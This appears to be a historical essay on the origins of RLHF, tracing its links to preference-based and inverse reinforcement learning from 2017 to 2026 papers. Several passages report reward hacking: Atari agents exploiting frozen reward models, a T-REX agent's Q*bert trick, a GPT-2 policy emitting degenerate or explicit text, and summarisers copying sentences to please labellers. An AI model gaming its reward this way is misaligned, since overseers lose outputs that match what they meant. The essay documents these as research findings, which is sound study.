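The paper's three NIPS reviewers saw it as a continuation of PbRL. One called the method a trivial extension of earlier work on preferences. Another hesitated to accept it because it was too similar to PbRL methods such as that of Wirth et al. (2016). None of them mentioned IRL. The reviewers were right about the algorithm's ancestry, but the increase in scale was itself a substantial result, because nobody had previously shown that people could train deep reinforcement learning agents at an affordable cost.

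### What deep IRL contributed

In the introduction to their 2017 paper, Christiano and colleagues present IRL as an option for tasks that somebody can demonstrate, but point out that it is "not directly applicable" to behaviour that people find hard to demonstrate, such as controlling a robot with many joints and an inhuman shape. They objected to demonstrations as the source of the reward, not to inferring a reward, which their own method depends on.

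Later in the paper, they place their work in a recent trend of scaling up reward learning with deep networks. Their example for IRL is *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016). The main computational problem in maximum entropy IRL is that fitting a reward requires Z, a sum over every possible trajectory. Nobody can compute this sum exactly for a real robot, so *Guided Cost Learning* estimates it from samples.

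Random samples would give unreliable estimates of Z, because a few good trajectories can account for nearly all of it. Suppose there are 1,000 possible trajectories, and ten have a return of 0 while the rest have a return of −10. Each good trajectory adds 1 to the sum and each bad one adds 0.000045, so Z is about 10. A random sample of 50 misses all ten good trajectories about 60% of the time, and the estimate of Z is then about 0.05.

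Finn and colleagues drew samples from the policy they were training, which produced good trajectories more and more often. They divided each sample's contribution by the probability of drawing it, so that good trajectories did not inflate the estimate by appearing frequently. They used each batch of the robot's attempts to both improve the policy and correct the reward. Earlier IRL algorithms had solved a complete reinforcement learning problem every time they adjusted the reward, whereas this one adjusted the reward between small improvements to the policy. Using this algorithm, a real robot learned from human demonstrations to place a dish gently in a rack, with a neural network as the reward function and no hand-designed features.

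A year before the 2017 paper, deep IRL already trained a neural network reward alongside a policy, but the two methods use the learner's behaviour for different purposes. Finn and colleagues needed it to estimate Z, and no human had to look at it, whereas Christiano and colleagues needed it for people to compare, and their formula has no Z to estimate. Akrour's loop also already alternated between reward and policy. The 2017 paper presents guided cost learning as another case of the same trend and does not credit it with any part of the algorithm.

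Ho and Ermon made a more specific contribution. They asked why anyone who only wants to imitate an expert should bother to learn a reward first. They proved that running IRL and then reinforcement learning on the result amounts to finding a policy π that minimises

ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E) − H(π)

Here ρ_π is how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there, with later steps discounted, and ρ_E is the same for the expert. H measures how varied the policy's actions are. The function ψ* measures the mismatch between the policy and the expert, and its form depends on how the IRL step penalizes different rewards. If that step penalizes all rewards equally, the policy matches the expert's frequencies exactly.

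Their algorithm therefore aims for the match directly. A discriminator network learns to distinguish the learner's actions from the expert's, and TRPO trains the policy to produce actions that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. Both networks keep changing during training, so the reward for the policy changes too, as in the 2017 method. The experts in the experiments were themselves trained programs. On a simulated humanoid robot, the algorithm matched the expert's performance, while direct copying never exceeded 60% of it.

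The discriminator's output is only a temporary reward. Once the policy imitates the expert perfectly, the discriminator can no longer distinguish the two and scores all their actions alike, so its output no longer describes the goal. Christiano and colleagues wanted a reward model that would still rank good behaviour above bad as the agent improved. They took from Ho and Ermon evidence that policy gradients work when the reward changes during training.

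TRPO is a general-purpose algorithm, so using it does not make a method IRL. Pieter Abbeel, who helped develop it, also co-wrote the papers on apprenticeship learning, guided cost learning and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). His career shows how closely IRL and deep reinforcement learning were connected at Berkeley.

### The claim to be a cooperative game

Christiano and colleagues make their most explicit link to IRL in the paper's full version, where they briefly remark that their work could be seen as a specific instance of CIRL, the game in which only the human knows the reward and both players try to maximise it. In this instance, the human can act only by stating preferences.

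The two settings correspond. The hidden parameter θ is whatever makes the person prefer one clip to another, and her actions are the four answers she can give. The robot acts in the simulator, observes her answers, and does well if its behaviour earns a high reward by her standards.

However, the remark describes the problem, not how the algorithm solves it. In CIRL, the robot has a probability distribution over θ and chooses its actions by considering both this uncertainty and the chance to learn more. The policy in the 2017 method maximises the average of the three reward models. Suppose that two of them give a risky action a reward of 5 and the third gives it −4, while all three give a safe action 1.9. The risky action averages 2, so the policy takes it.

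Now suppose that the robot could first ask the person about the risky action, that asking would reduce its reward by 0.1, and that the three models are equally likely to be right. She would approve two times out of three, and the robot would get 5. Otherwise it would take the safe action and get 1.9. The expected reward is 3.97, or 3.87 after subtracting the 0.1 for asking. This is more than 2, so a CIRL robot would ask. The 2017 policy cannot make this calculation because a separate rule chooses the questions. That rule depends on how much the models disagree about the person's preference, but not on how much the agent stands to lose.

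The 2017 method also leaves out the human's side of the CIRL game. In CIRL, the human can choose her actions to teach the robot, but Christiano and colleagues' contractors had no such role. They were told to pick the clip in which better things happened and to ignore how the agent had got into its situation, so exaggerating a preference to steer the agent would have broken the rules. The reward model then treated their answers as honest but noisy reports.

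Almost any method in which a machine learns a goal from a person can be written as a CIRL game if the person's options are narrow enough. APRIL would count as one too, although Akrour's group developed it four years before CIRL existed. The remark is therefore weak evidence that the algorithm descends from CIRL, but better evidence that Christiano and his co-authors knew the work of Russell's group and saw themselves as working on the same problem. They also express this aim in the paper's conclusion, where they look forward to powerful systems that serve "complex human values rather than low-complexity goals".

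The conference version omits the remark about CIRL. This probably does not reflect a change of mind, because the whole related-work discussion is shorter there and also omits comparisons with several other methods.

### How others described the result

OpenAI described its algorithm as finding the reward function that "best explains the human's judgments". This is close to Russell's 1998 definition of IRL, with judgements in place of behaviour, although neither company mentioned IRL in its announcement. Both problems are inverse because the researcher works back from what a person does or says to a reward.

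*Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), a survey, linked the 2017 method to both lines. It classed the method as an extension of PbRL to deep networks, with the goal of learning a hidden human reward "as in IRL, but from human preference instead of a human policy". Researchers who built on the algorithm mostly kept the PbRL label. *B-Pref* (2021), a PbRL benchmark, used the 2017 method as its basic framework, but warned that the method's model of human choice could lead to poor inferences if people made different kinds of errors than it assumed.

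## 2018 to 2022: demonstrations return and the method moves to language models

The 2017 method learned from comparisons alone, which caused two problems. An agent that explores at random may never do anything worth preferring, so a person comparing its clips can teach it little. Comparisons also convey information slowly. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) put the rate at a few hundred bits per hour in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They addressed both problems by adding demonstrations, the usual data of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Three of the six researchers had also worked on the 2017 paper.

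### Demonstrations as a starting point and as winning clips

An expert game tester recorded between three and nine episodes of each of nine Atari games, and the researchers first trained the agent on these recordings. The agent was a network that estimates how much reward will follow each possible action and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Pretraining taught it to copy the expert by penalizing it unless its estimate for the expert's action exceeded its estimates for all other actions by a fixed margin. The agent then played the game, an annotator compared clips of about 1.7 seconds, and the reward model and the agent improved together, much as in 2017.

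In some experiments, the researchers also used the recordings to train the reward model. They paired each clip from the first round of comparisons with a random clip of the expert, and automatically labelled the expert's clip as better. The first 500 comparisons contained 1,000 clips, so this produced 1,000 extra labels without more work from the annotator.

These automatic labels bring an IRL assumption, that the expert outperforms the learner, into a preference-based method. Ibarz and colleagues describe them as closely related to generative adversarial imitation learning, which they class as a form of IRL. The labels also resemble Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, which in effect ranks the expert above every attempt by the learner. But the automatic labels cover only the agent's early play, so if the agent later outplays the expert, no new label marks its play as worse.

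The table gives the expert's average score and the agent's scores after 6,800 comparisons, with and without the expert's help.

| Game | Expert's average | Agent with comparisons only | Agent with comparisons, demonstrations and automatic labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 |
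| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Hero | 71,023 | no gain from more comparisons | 35,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | no progress | 3,000 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | no progress | 52,000 |

Demonstrations mattered most in the last three games, which the researchers had chosen for being hard to explore. Even a fifth of the recordings, usually a single episode, helped significantly. Across the games, demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

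The researchers compared their method with pure imitation of the expert. Their summary says it beat imitation in seven of the nine games, but in their detailed results it did better in every game except Private Eye, and in six games it did so with every amount of feedback they tried. In Private Eye, comparisons made the agent considerably worse than a pure imitator unless the automatic labels were also used.

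Using the expert's recordings could also hurt the agent's performance. In Enduro, the expert was a fairly weak player, and agents did better without the recordings. In Breakout, good players send the ball through a gap so that it bounces around behind the wall of bricks. The expert never did this, and the automatic labels lowered the agent's score. Assuming that the expert's clip is always better carries this risk, as in IRL.

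A program that read the game score made most of the comparisons. When contractors made them instead, the agent usually did about as well, but it did clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotator marked down clips in which the character died, although the game does not deduct points for dying, and the agent became passive. The contractors also labelled 5% to 10% of the pairs incorrectly.

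In a last experiment, the researchers trained a new agent on a finished reward model without updating the model further. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agent found loopholes that raised its predicted reward while its true score collapsed. The researchers found no lasting failures of this kind when people kept comparing clips during training. This result became important when the method moved to text, because OpenAI's researchers no longer updated the reward model while the policy trained.

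### T-REX and the name "inverse"

IRL researchers moved the other way, from demonstrations towards comparisons. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, an algorithm designed to train a learner that far outperforms its demonstrator. Most IRL algorithms cannot do this because they look for a reward under which the demonstrator is nearly optimal. T-REX instead starts from several demonstrations ranked from worst to best and looks for a reward that explains the ranking.

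Suppose three robots run 10, 20 and 30 metres before they fall, and a person ranks the longer runs higher. A reward that makes the 30-metre run nearly optimal can fit this ranking, but a robot trained on it gains little by running farther. A reward of 1 per metre also fits the ranking, and it scores a 100-metre run higher than any run the person saw.

T-REX fits a neural network reward to the ranked pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss from the 2017 paper, but leaves out the allowance for random answers. Brown and colleagues cite that paper and Ibarz's as evidence that this loss works for neural networks. The ranking also rules out the all-zero reward that troubled Ng and Russell, because that reward gives every trajectory the same return and so cannot rank one above another.

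Twelve demonstrations contain only 66 pairs, which is very little data for a network that learns from video game images. The researchers cut the games into shorter clips and made 6,000 pairs from them, giving each clip the rank of the game it came from. Some of these labels are wrong, because a weak player sometimes plays well. To avoid the worst errors, they never paired a late clip from a worse game with an earlier clip from a better one.

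In the main experiments, the demonstrations came from partly trained agents, and the researchers ranked them by true score. T-REX outscored the best demonstration in seven of eight Atari games and more than doubled its score in four. In Breakout it averaged 221 points, while the best demonstration scored 32. In Hero, though, it scored zero, while the best demonstration scored over 13,000. The reward it learned for Pong favoured long games without a clear winner, much like the endless rallies of 2017.

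High scores did not always mean that the algorithm had found the right reward. In Q*bert, T-REX scored over 32,000 when the best demonstration had 800, but the learned reward matched the true score poorly. The agent had learned to make an enemy jump off the edge repeatedly, which no demonstration contained. This result shows that the agent could outperform the demonstrations, but it is weak evidence that the algorithm had inferred the demonstrators' goal.

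T-REX also worked with rankings made by people. Online workers who compared pairs of the demonstrations chose the higher-scoring one between 59% and 88% of the time, depending on the game. With these noisy rankings, T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. In another test, the researchers ranked a robot's later attempts above its earlier ones, assuming that a learner improves with practice. This worked about as well as the true ranking in most cases.

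Brown and colleagues call T-REX an IRL algorithm, although it shares its loss with the best-known preference-based method. It also fits the reward without solving a control problem, and the need to solve one was the clearest difference between IRL and RLHF. They note that, given rankings, learning the reward is a classification problem that requires no access to the environment. They also write that their work "can be seen as a form of preference-based policy learning", citing Akrour's group. Later researchers kept the IRL label. *SLOT-V* (2022), a paper on robot movements that an observer can easily interpret, presents T-REX as an IRL algorithm and trains it as a classifier of ranked pairs.

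Brown and colleagues evidently called T-REX inverse reinforcement learning because of its data, which they call demonstrations, and not because of its loss function. Most of these demonstrations were practice runs by a reinforcement learning agent, which is also what people judged in the 2017 work on preferences. T-REX differed from that work mainly in timing, since it received all its rankings before it trained a policy, and nobody judged what the new policy did. Ibarz and colleagues had real expert demonstrations and used them in two ways, but presented their paper as a successor to the 2017 work. Sorting the two papers by name therefore gives a different history from sorting them by algorithm.

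### IRL as one kind of reward modelling

In November 2018, the same month as the paper by Ibarz, an overlapping group at DeepMind proposed a category that covered both demonstrations and comparisons. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) defined reward modelling as learning a reward function from interaction with a user and optimising it with reinforcement learning. The user may give demonstrations, scores, comparisons or other feedback. Under this definition, IRL is "one approach to reward modeling" and the 2017 method is another, with no implication that either developed from the other.

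Leike and colleagues found two faults with existing IRL. First, behaviour does not determine a unique reward, and there is no general way to infer the reward if the human may be irrational in unknown ways. Second, IRL assumes that people act directly to get what they want, even when doing so is an inefficient way to show a machine what that is.

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the game in which only the human knows the reward, was a response to the second fault. Leike and colleagues treat CIRL as a formal model of reward modelling but doubt that it is practical. The designer, who could not specify a reward, must now specify the robot's initial beliefs about which rewards are likely. The best solution also requires the human to follow a particular strategy, and nobody can make a real user do so. Finally, the human in the game observes her own reward function, but if real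 people could do that, they could write it down for the machine and would not need the game.

Leike and colleagues kept two ideas from CIRL: that an agent should optimise a reward it cannot see directly, and that the hard part is finding efficient ways for people to communicate what they intend. This is better evidence of a link between IRL and RLHF than the brief remark about CIRL in the 2017 paper, because they explain which ideas they accept and which they reject. The link is in how they state the problem, and they looked to experiments such as those of 2017 and 2018 for a working algorithm.

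Leike and colleagues also saw IRL as a way to test a trained agent, by measuring what they call the reward-result gap. Suppose researchers train an agent on a reward model, then use a perfect IRL algorithm to infer a reward from the agent's behaviour. The gap is the difference between the two rewards, and any gap shows that the agent is not pursuing the goal the researchers gave it.

Their aim was narrower than Russell's. They wanted a user to be able to communicate her intentions "for the task at hand", and set aside the question of whose preferences a machine should serve. In Christiano's terms, this is closer to narrow than to ambitious value learning. But they also wanted the method to work for tasks that people cannot judge unaided. If an agent writes a fantasy novel, for instance, other agents could summarise the plot and check the characters' development, and the user could rely on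 their reports to evaluate the book. She would train these agents by reward modelling too. The approach depends on people finding it easier to evaluate a result than to produce it, which preference-based reinforcement learning (PbRL) had assumed from the start.

### Whole texts instead of clips

A year later, OpenAI applied the method to a language model. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), including Christiano and Amodei, trained a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters on four tasks: continuing a passage of fiction in a cheerful style, continuing one with vivid physical description, summarising Reddit posts, and summarising news articles.

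In 2017, the reward model had assigned a reward to each step of a clip, and the clip's score was the sum. For text, it scored a prompt and a complete continuation together, so the unit of judgement was again a whole trajectory, as it had been for Akrour's group. People also compared responses to the same prompt, so the alternatives started from the same state. Wilson and colleagues had required this in 2012, when it was a serious restriction for robots. It is easy with a language model, because the researcher only has to enter the prompt again. Both features are natural choices for text, and nothing suggests that OpenAI's researchers took either from the older papers.

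Reading takes time, so the researchers showed people four continuations of each prompt and asked for the best one. They fitted the reward model with

P(y chosen) = exp(r(x, y)) / [sum of exp(r) over the four continuations]

If the four continuations have scores of 2, 1, 1 and 0, the model predicts that a person will choose the first one 53% of the time. The formula is a case of Luce's choice rule, and with two continuations it becomes the Bradley-Terry model.

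The reward model began as a copy of GPT-2, so it already represented much about language, whereas the 2017 Atari network had to learn from scratch what the pixels meant. For the two style tasks, 5,000 comparisons were enough to train a model whose continuations labellers preferred to the original model's in 88% of cases for cheerfulness and 86% for description.

### The penalty for leaving the starting model

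Ziegler and colleagues subtracted a KL penalty from the reward, as OpenAI later did for InstructGPT. They credit the penalty to Natasha Jaques and colleagues, who worked on models of music and dialogue. The KL penalty, one of the best-known parts of RLHF for language models, therefore has a documented source outside both PbRL and IRL.

Without the penalty, the policy wrote meaningless strings of cheerful words, including "easily easily easily!" The reward model had not been trained on such text and scored it too highly. The penalty kept the policy close to ordinary text, where the reward model's scores were more reliable. It also kept the output varied and used the original model to keep continuations coherent.

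With the penalty in place, the policy that scores highest is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β)

where π₀ is the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that the starting model gives response A 90% of the time and response B 10%, and that B scores 1 point higher. With β at 0.5, the best policy gives B 45% of the time. With β at 0.1, it almost always gives B.

If the starting model gave all responses equal probability and β were 1, this would be the formula that Ziebart and colleagues used for human demonstrators in maximum entropy IRL. They used it to infer an unknown reward from behaviour. Ziegler and colleagues were not doing IRL, despite the similar mathematics, because in RLHF the reward model comes first and the formula describes the behaviour that training is meant to produce.

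### From continuous feedback to batches

On the summarisation tasks, Ziegler and colleagues first collected comparisons throughout training, as in the 2017 work. Labellers preferred the resulting summaries to those produced by collecting all the comparisons at the start in about 65% of cases. On the style tasks, collecting comparisons throughout training made no difference.

Continuous collection was also hard to manage. A fault in any one process stopped the others, and the researchers often discovered that a labeller was unreliable only after training the reward model on that person's answers. One night, a programming error reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty. The model still wrote fluently but was now being trained to get the lowest possible ratings. The labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers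 were asleep and noticed only when training had finished.

Quality control also failed in a less dramatic way. The summarisation models mostly copied whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news. Labellers preferred these summaries to human-written ones in 96% and 84% of comparisons, and they preferred a program that copied the first three sentences to the models. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that labellers were looking for copied sentences as a quick way to check accuracy. The models had learned to produce summaries that labellers rewarded but that did not match what the researchers meant by a good summary.

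They concluded that it would be better to collect a large batch of comparisons, train the reward model, keep it fixed while the policy trains, and then repeat. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, followed this plan to train models of up to 6.7 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using about 65,000 comparisons. They returned to choices between two items and the ordinary pairwise loss. They trained labellers carefully and answered their questions in a shared chat room. As a result, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another.

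People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to human-written ones 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times as large that had only been trained to imitate human summaries. People still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries in about 65% of comparisons after an adjustment for length.

The policy first learned to imitate the human-written summaries. Some of these summaries also appeared in the comparisons, as expert clips had in the Atari work. There the demonstration had won automatically, but here a person decided which summary was better. The automatic rule would often have been wrong for summaries, since people usually preferred the trained model's.

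When feedback was collected in batches, people could not correct the reward model between batches if the policy found a loophole in it. Experiments in Atari with fixed reward models had already shown this problem. Stiennon and colleagues give a similar reason for the KL penalty, which stops the policy from producing text too unlike anything the reward model has seen. The penalty thus partly replaced continuous feedback as a protection against loopholes.

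| Work | What people compare | Form of the judgement | Penalty for leaving the starting model | When the judgements arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | clips of 1 to 2 seconds | better of two | no | throughout training |
| Ziegler and colleagues | continuations or summaries of one text | best of four | yes | throughout training or all at the start |
| Stiennon and colleagues | summaries of one post | better of two | yes | in large batches |
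| Ouyang and colleagues | responses to one prompt | ranking of four to nine | yes | mostly before reinforcement learning |

All four teams fitted a reward model to human choices and used a policy gradient algorithm to maximise the predicted reward. The language model researchers used proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Ibarz and colleagues had shown that other algorithms also work by training an Atari agent that learned the values of actions instead.

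The last column weakens one argument for placing RLHF with PbRL. Kaufmann and colleagues left pure IRL out of their survey because its data usually arrive in one batch, but InstructGPT's data arrived in much the same way. InstructGPT is still connected to PbRL because people mostly judged output that models had generated.

### InstructGPT's demonstrations are imitation

InstructGPT applied the method to written instructions of almost any kind. It used demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and rankings for about 33,000. The rankings contained between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, up from the 5,500 used to train the Atari agents of 2017.

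InstructGPT's training begins with imitation of contractors' demonstrations, which only makes the contractors' text more probable. This step produces a policy but no separate function for scoring new answers, so it is not IRL, although the demonstrations make InstructGPT look like a combination of IRL and PbRL.

Stiennon and colleagues point out that imitation training does not distinguish important errors from unimportant ones. If a contractor wrote "large" and the year 1969, the model receives the same kind of penalty for finding "big" more likely than "large" as for finding 1996 more likely than 1969. Imitation also teaches the model to reproduce careless answers along with good ones. A reward could correct both faults because it could rank a true answer in unexpected words above a false one in familiar words.

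An IRL researcher would have treated the same 13,000 answers as choices by contractors with a goal, looked for a reward under which those answers beat the alternatives, and trained the model on that reward. The automatic labels of Ibarz and colleagues are a simple version of this idea. OpenAI instead learned InstructGPT's reward from the rankings and used the demonstrations mainly to give the model a good starting point. Ibarz's agent had needed demonstrations for a similar reason, since comparisons are of little use until a learner produces something worth comparing.

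### What the language model papers cite

Papers gradually stopped citing the older research. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues still cited Akrour, Wilson and the 2017 survey on PbRL, and Ng and Russell, Abbeel and Ng, and Ziebart on IRL. Leike and colleagues also cited both lines of research and discussed CIRL at length.

Ziegler and colleagues mention "a long history of work" on learning reward models from people, but give no references for it. Their bibliography includes the 2017 paper and the papers by Ibarz and Leike, but nothing by Akrour or Wilson, no paper by Ng and Russell, and no work on CIRL.

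In their section on related work, Stiennon and colleagues trace their reward model to "learning to rank", a field that fits models to judgements or clicks to sort search results. They describe the training of agents in simulated environments as "a related line of research", and mention neither PbRL nor IRL. This is surprising because Christiano led the team, and his 2017 paper had credited Akrour's group with the basic approach. The account is still defensible, since the pairwise loss is common in learning to rank, and Cheng and colleagues had started from the neighbouring field of preference learning when they helped to found PbRL.

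When Ouyang and colleagues introduce their method, they credit the 2017 paper and the one by Stiennon and colleagues. They cite Leike and colleagues for their aim of making models act in accordance with the user's intention. Both lines of citation reach the older research through at least one intermediate paper. The 2017 paper leads back to PbRL for the algorithm, and the paper by Leike and colleagues leads back to Russell and CIRL for the problem. A reader who checked only InstructGPT's immediate sources could easily conclude that RLHF began in 2017.

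The method's name also changed. Christiano and colleagues wrote of learning from human preferences, Leike of reward modelling, and Ziegler of reward learning. Ibarz and colleagues had already used the phrase "deep RL from human feedback" in 2018 to describe another group's work. In March 2022, Ouyang and colleagues used the full name "reinforcement learning from human feedback" with the abbreviation RLHF, and applied it to the papers of 2017 and 2020 as well. The abbreviation may be somewhat older. Because the name contains neither "preference-based" nor "inverse", it didn't point people who learned of the method through ChatGPT to either of the older fields.

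## 2023 to 2026: rival histories, and inverse methods applied to language models

By 2023 RLHF was well known enough for researchers to write its history. They disagreed about where it began, and earlier surveys had already classified the same papers in incompatible ways. Much of the disagreement comes from using different criteria for what counts as an ancestor of RLHF.

### Where researchers say RLHF came from

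Kaufmann and colleagues give the most detailed genealogy. They begin with methods such as TAMER but trace the modern form of RLHF to the two papers that introduced preference-based reinforcement learning (PbRL) in 2011. Part of their evidence is that the 2017 paper people now cite as the start of RLHF used the term PbRL. The name RLHF appeared in 2021 and 2022, and at first it also meant learning behaviour from relative feedback.

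The survey also distinguishes PbRL from RLHF by the kind of data used. PbRL covers comparisons and rankings, while RLHF also covers ratings, corrections, advice about actions and comments in ordinary language. The survey does not list demonstrations. It excludes pure inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) but includes methods that combine IRL with interactive improvement of the reward. This exclusion is a choice of scope and is not evidence that IRL had no influence.

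Eyke Hüllermeier, one of the survey's four authors, also co-wrote one of the two 2011 papers. He and Paul Weng, another of the four, published a further PbRL method in 2014. Both men contributed to this literature, so they know it well but are not neutral judges of its importance. The 2017 paper supports their account, although it credits its basic approach to Akrour's group rather than Hüllermeier's.

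PbRL researchers Wirth, Akrour, Neumann and Fürnkranz published their survey of the field in 2017, before the name RLHF was in use. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, the survey used the broad definition of PbRL, which includes learning a reward. This definition is technical and depends only on the data, so under it RLHF's reward model is no reason to look for a second ancestor.

Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, also used a technical test, but theirs was based on what the algorithm learns. They write that preference learning problems "are generally formulated as IRL problems", since recent methods of both kinds try to infer a hidden human reward. If demonstrations and comparisons are both evidence about one reward, an algorithm can combine them. Some researchers used demonstrations to form an initial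 probability distribution over rewards, then asked for comparisons to refine it.

But "generally" is too strong. Zhang and colleagues themselves define IRL as learning a reward from demonstrations. They also list earlier preference-based work that learned no reward, including Wilson's, which inferred a target policy.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, Sun and van der Schaar (2025) classify RLHF as both IRL and PbRL. They write that it can be viewed as an IRL method because it infers people's objectives from their feedback. But in a table of problem settings, they put it under PbRL, separate from IRL, because its data are preferences. They also put T-REX, an algorithm that learns from ranked demonstrations, under PbRL, although its inventors called it IRL.

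Other IRL researchers keep to the narrow definition. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues write in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that IRL and RLHF both learn a reward and a policy, but IRL learns from demonstrations and the agent's own behaviour, while RLHF learns from paired preferences.

Nathan Lambert, Thomas Gilbert and Tom Zick avoided choosing between PbRL and IRL in *Entangled Preferences* (2023). A draft chapter of Lambert's RLHF Book, which refers readers to that paper for a longer version, describes a convergence of research on human preferences, optimal control and deep learning. Each area contributed its own assumptions about what a preference is and how to optimise it. This account also applies a technical test, but to broad ideas instead of algorithms. It suits the parts of RLHF that came from neither PbRL nor IRL, such as the Bradley–Terry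 model and the KL penalty. It does not identify who first combined human comparisons, a fitted score and a search for better policies, a question the PbRL account answers best.

None of these accounts relies mainly on the test of aims, by which IRL has its strongest claim.

### Why infer a reward from demonstrations?

Other researchers were meanwhile applying IRL to language models. In *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) noted that developers fit a reward model to comparisons but usually only train the language model to imitate demonstrations, a step known as supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They found this odd because demonstrations also reflect the preferences of the people who write them.

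One argument for inferring a reward is that an imitator's errors accumulate. A model trained only on experts' text may write something no expert would, and then has to continue from an unfamiliar position. Sun and van der Schaar review a 2011 theorem about this problem. If an imitator errs at a rate ε in situations an expert would reach, its expected number of mistakes over T steps can grow in proportion to T²ε. If it trains in the situations it reaches itself, with an expert correcting it, the number grows only in proportion to Tε. For 100 tokens and an ε of 0.001, these terms are 10 and 0.1. IRL has no expert available to correct the model during training, but a learned reward can score whatever the model writes.

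### Learning a reward from demonstrations, step by step

Li and colleagues' method, reward-learning fine-tuning (RFT), searches for the reward that makes the demonstrations most probable. It assumes that the policy is optimal for that reward under a KL penalty, so π(y | x) is again proportional to π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β), where π₀ is the starting model. This is essentially maximum entropy IRL, with whole answers as trajectories and a pre-trained model instead of a uniform distribution over them.

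Turning these numbers into probabilities requires Z(x), their sum over every possible answer to prompt x, which nobody can compute. Li and colleagues prove that they can replace it with the model's own answers. The part of the new objective that trains the reward is

[r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ)] / β

Here y is the human's answer and ỹ is an answer by the current model. The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Take some prompts with their human answers, and have the current model answer the same prompts.
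2. Adjust the reward model to raise the scores of the human answers and lower those of the model's answers.
3. Adjust the policy towards the best one for the new reward, and return to step 1.

If the model gives the same answer as the human, the two changes in step 2 cancel, so the reward changes less as the model's answers become more like the demonstrations. Finn and colleagues had used a robot's attempts in much the same way to estimate Z.

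Li and colleagues point out that RLHF's reward training also contrasts two scores. But in RLHF a person decides which answer is better, while RFT always treats the human answer as better, as Abbeel and Ng's algorithm does with the expert's behavior.

Li and colleagues illustrate how IRL differs from ordinary fine-tuning with a prompt that has three possible answers. The starting model gives each a probability of one third, and the only demonstration is the third answer. Ordinary fine-tuning raises that answer's probability to 100%. If rewards must lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.5, IRL raises it to only 79%. Li and colleagues consider this an advantage, because the starting model may know good answers that nobody demonstrated. However, the smaller increase comes from the KL penalty and the cap on rewards, and without the cap IRL would also push the probability towards 100%.

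A more informative test used a collection of paired responses from Anthropic. Li and colleagues kept only the responses that people had preferred and trained models on them as demonstrations. They then checked which response in each held-out pair the models assigned a higher probability. For the fine-tuned model it tended to be the rejected response, while for the models trained by IRL it was the preferred one, although neither kind of model had seen a rejected response in training. This is good evidence that demonstrations contain information that imitation does not extract. But people had selected these demonstrations by comparing responses, so the experiment still relied on preference data.

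Li and colleagues also report that their approach did better than ordinary fine-tuning in almost all their tests. Their main example is a small increase, from 59.47% to 61.03%, on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a collection of standard benchmarks.

### Fine-tuning as a special case

Wulfmeier and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, derived a form of IRL that contains ordinary fine-tuning. For each token a that the demonstrator wrote after context s, their algorithm minimises

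λ [v(s) + log π(a | s) − γv(s′)]² − log π(a | s)

The last term is ordinary fine-tuning, which makes the demonstrator's token more probable. The squared term links a token's probability to its consequences. In it, v estimates how much a context is worth given what can still follow, and s′ is the context after the token. If γ is 1 and the model gives a token a probability of 0.5, whose logarithm is −0.69, the squared term is zero when the token lowers the estimated value by 0.69. λ sets the weight of the squared term, and when λ is zero, only fine-tuning remains.

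They tested the method on summaries, school mathematics and translation, with models of up to 3 billion parameters. It performed as well as ordinary fine-tuning or somewhat better, and produced more varied answers. The gains in performance were larger with small datasets and long answers.

The algorithm can train entirely on recorded demonstrations. When Wulfmeier and colleagues also let a model train on its own output, its answers to the mathematics problems became more varied but hardly more accurate. This result fits poorly with the argument about accumulating errors, which predicts that such training should help. They attribute it to a language model's inability to delete a wrong token, which gives the model little opportunity to learn how to recover from one.

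### A reward with eight features

Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, returned to hand-picked features, which Abbeel and Ng had used in 2004. Their method, PARED, describes each answer by eight numbers, including its length, its mix of topics, and another language model's ratings of its helpfulness and harmlessness. A simple classifier learns to use these numbers to tell demonstrations from the policy's answers. An answer's reward is the logarithm of the probability the classifier assigns to it being a demonstration. The researchers refit the classifier as the policy changes and can inspect it to see which features the reward favours.

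The main experiment trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer children and adults differently. The table shows how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's, excluding ties.

| Training | With 4,000 demonstrations | With 500 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 64.6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, then PARED | 85.8% | 65.5% |

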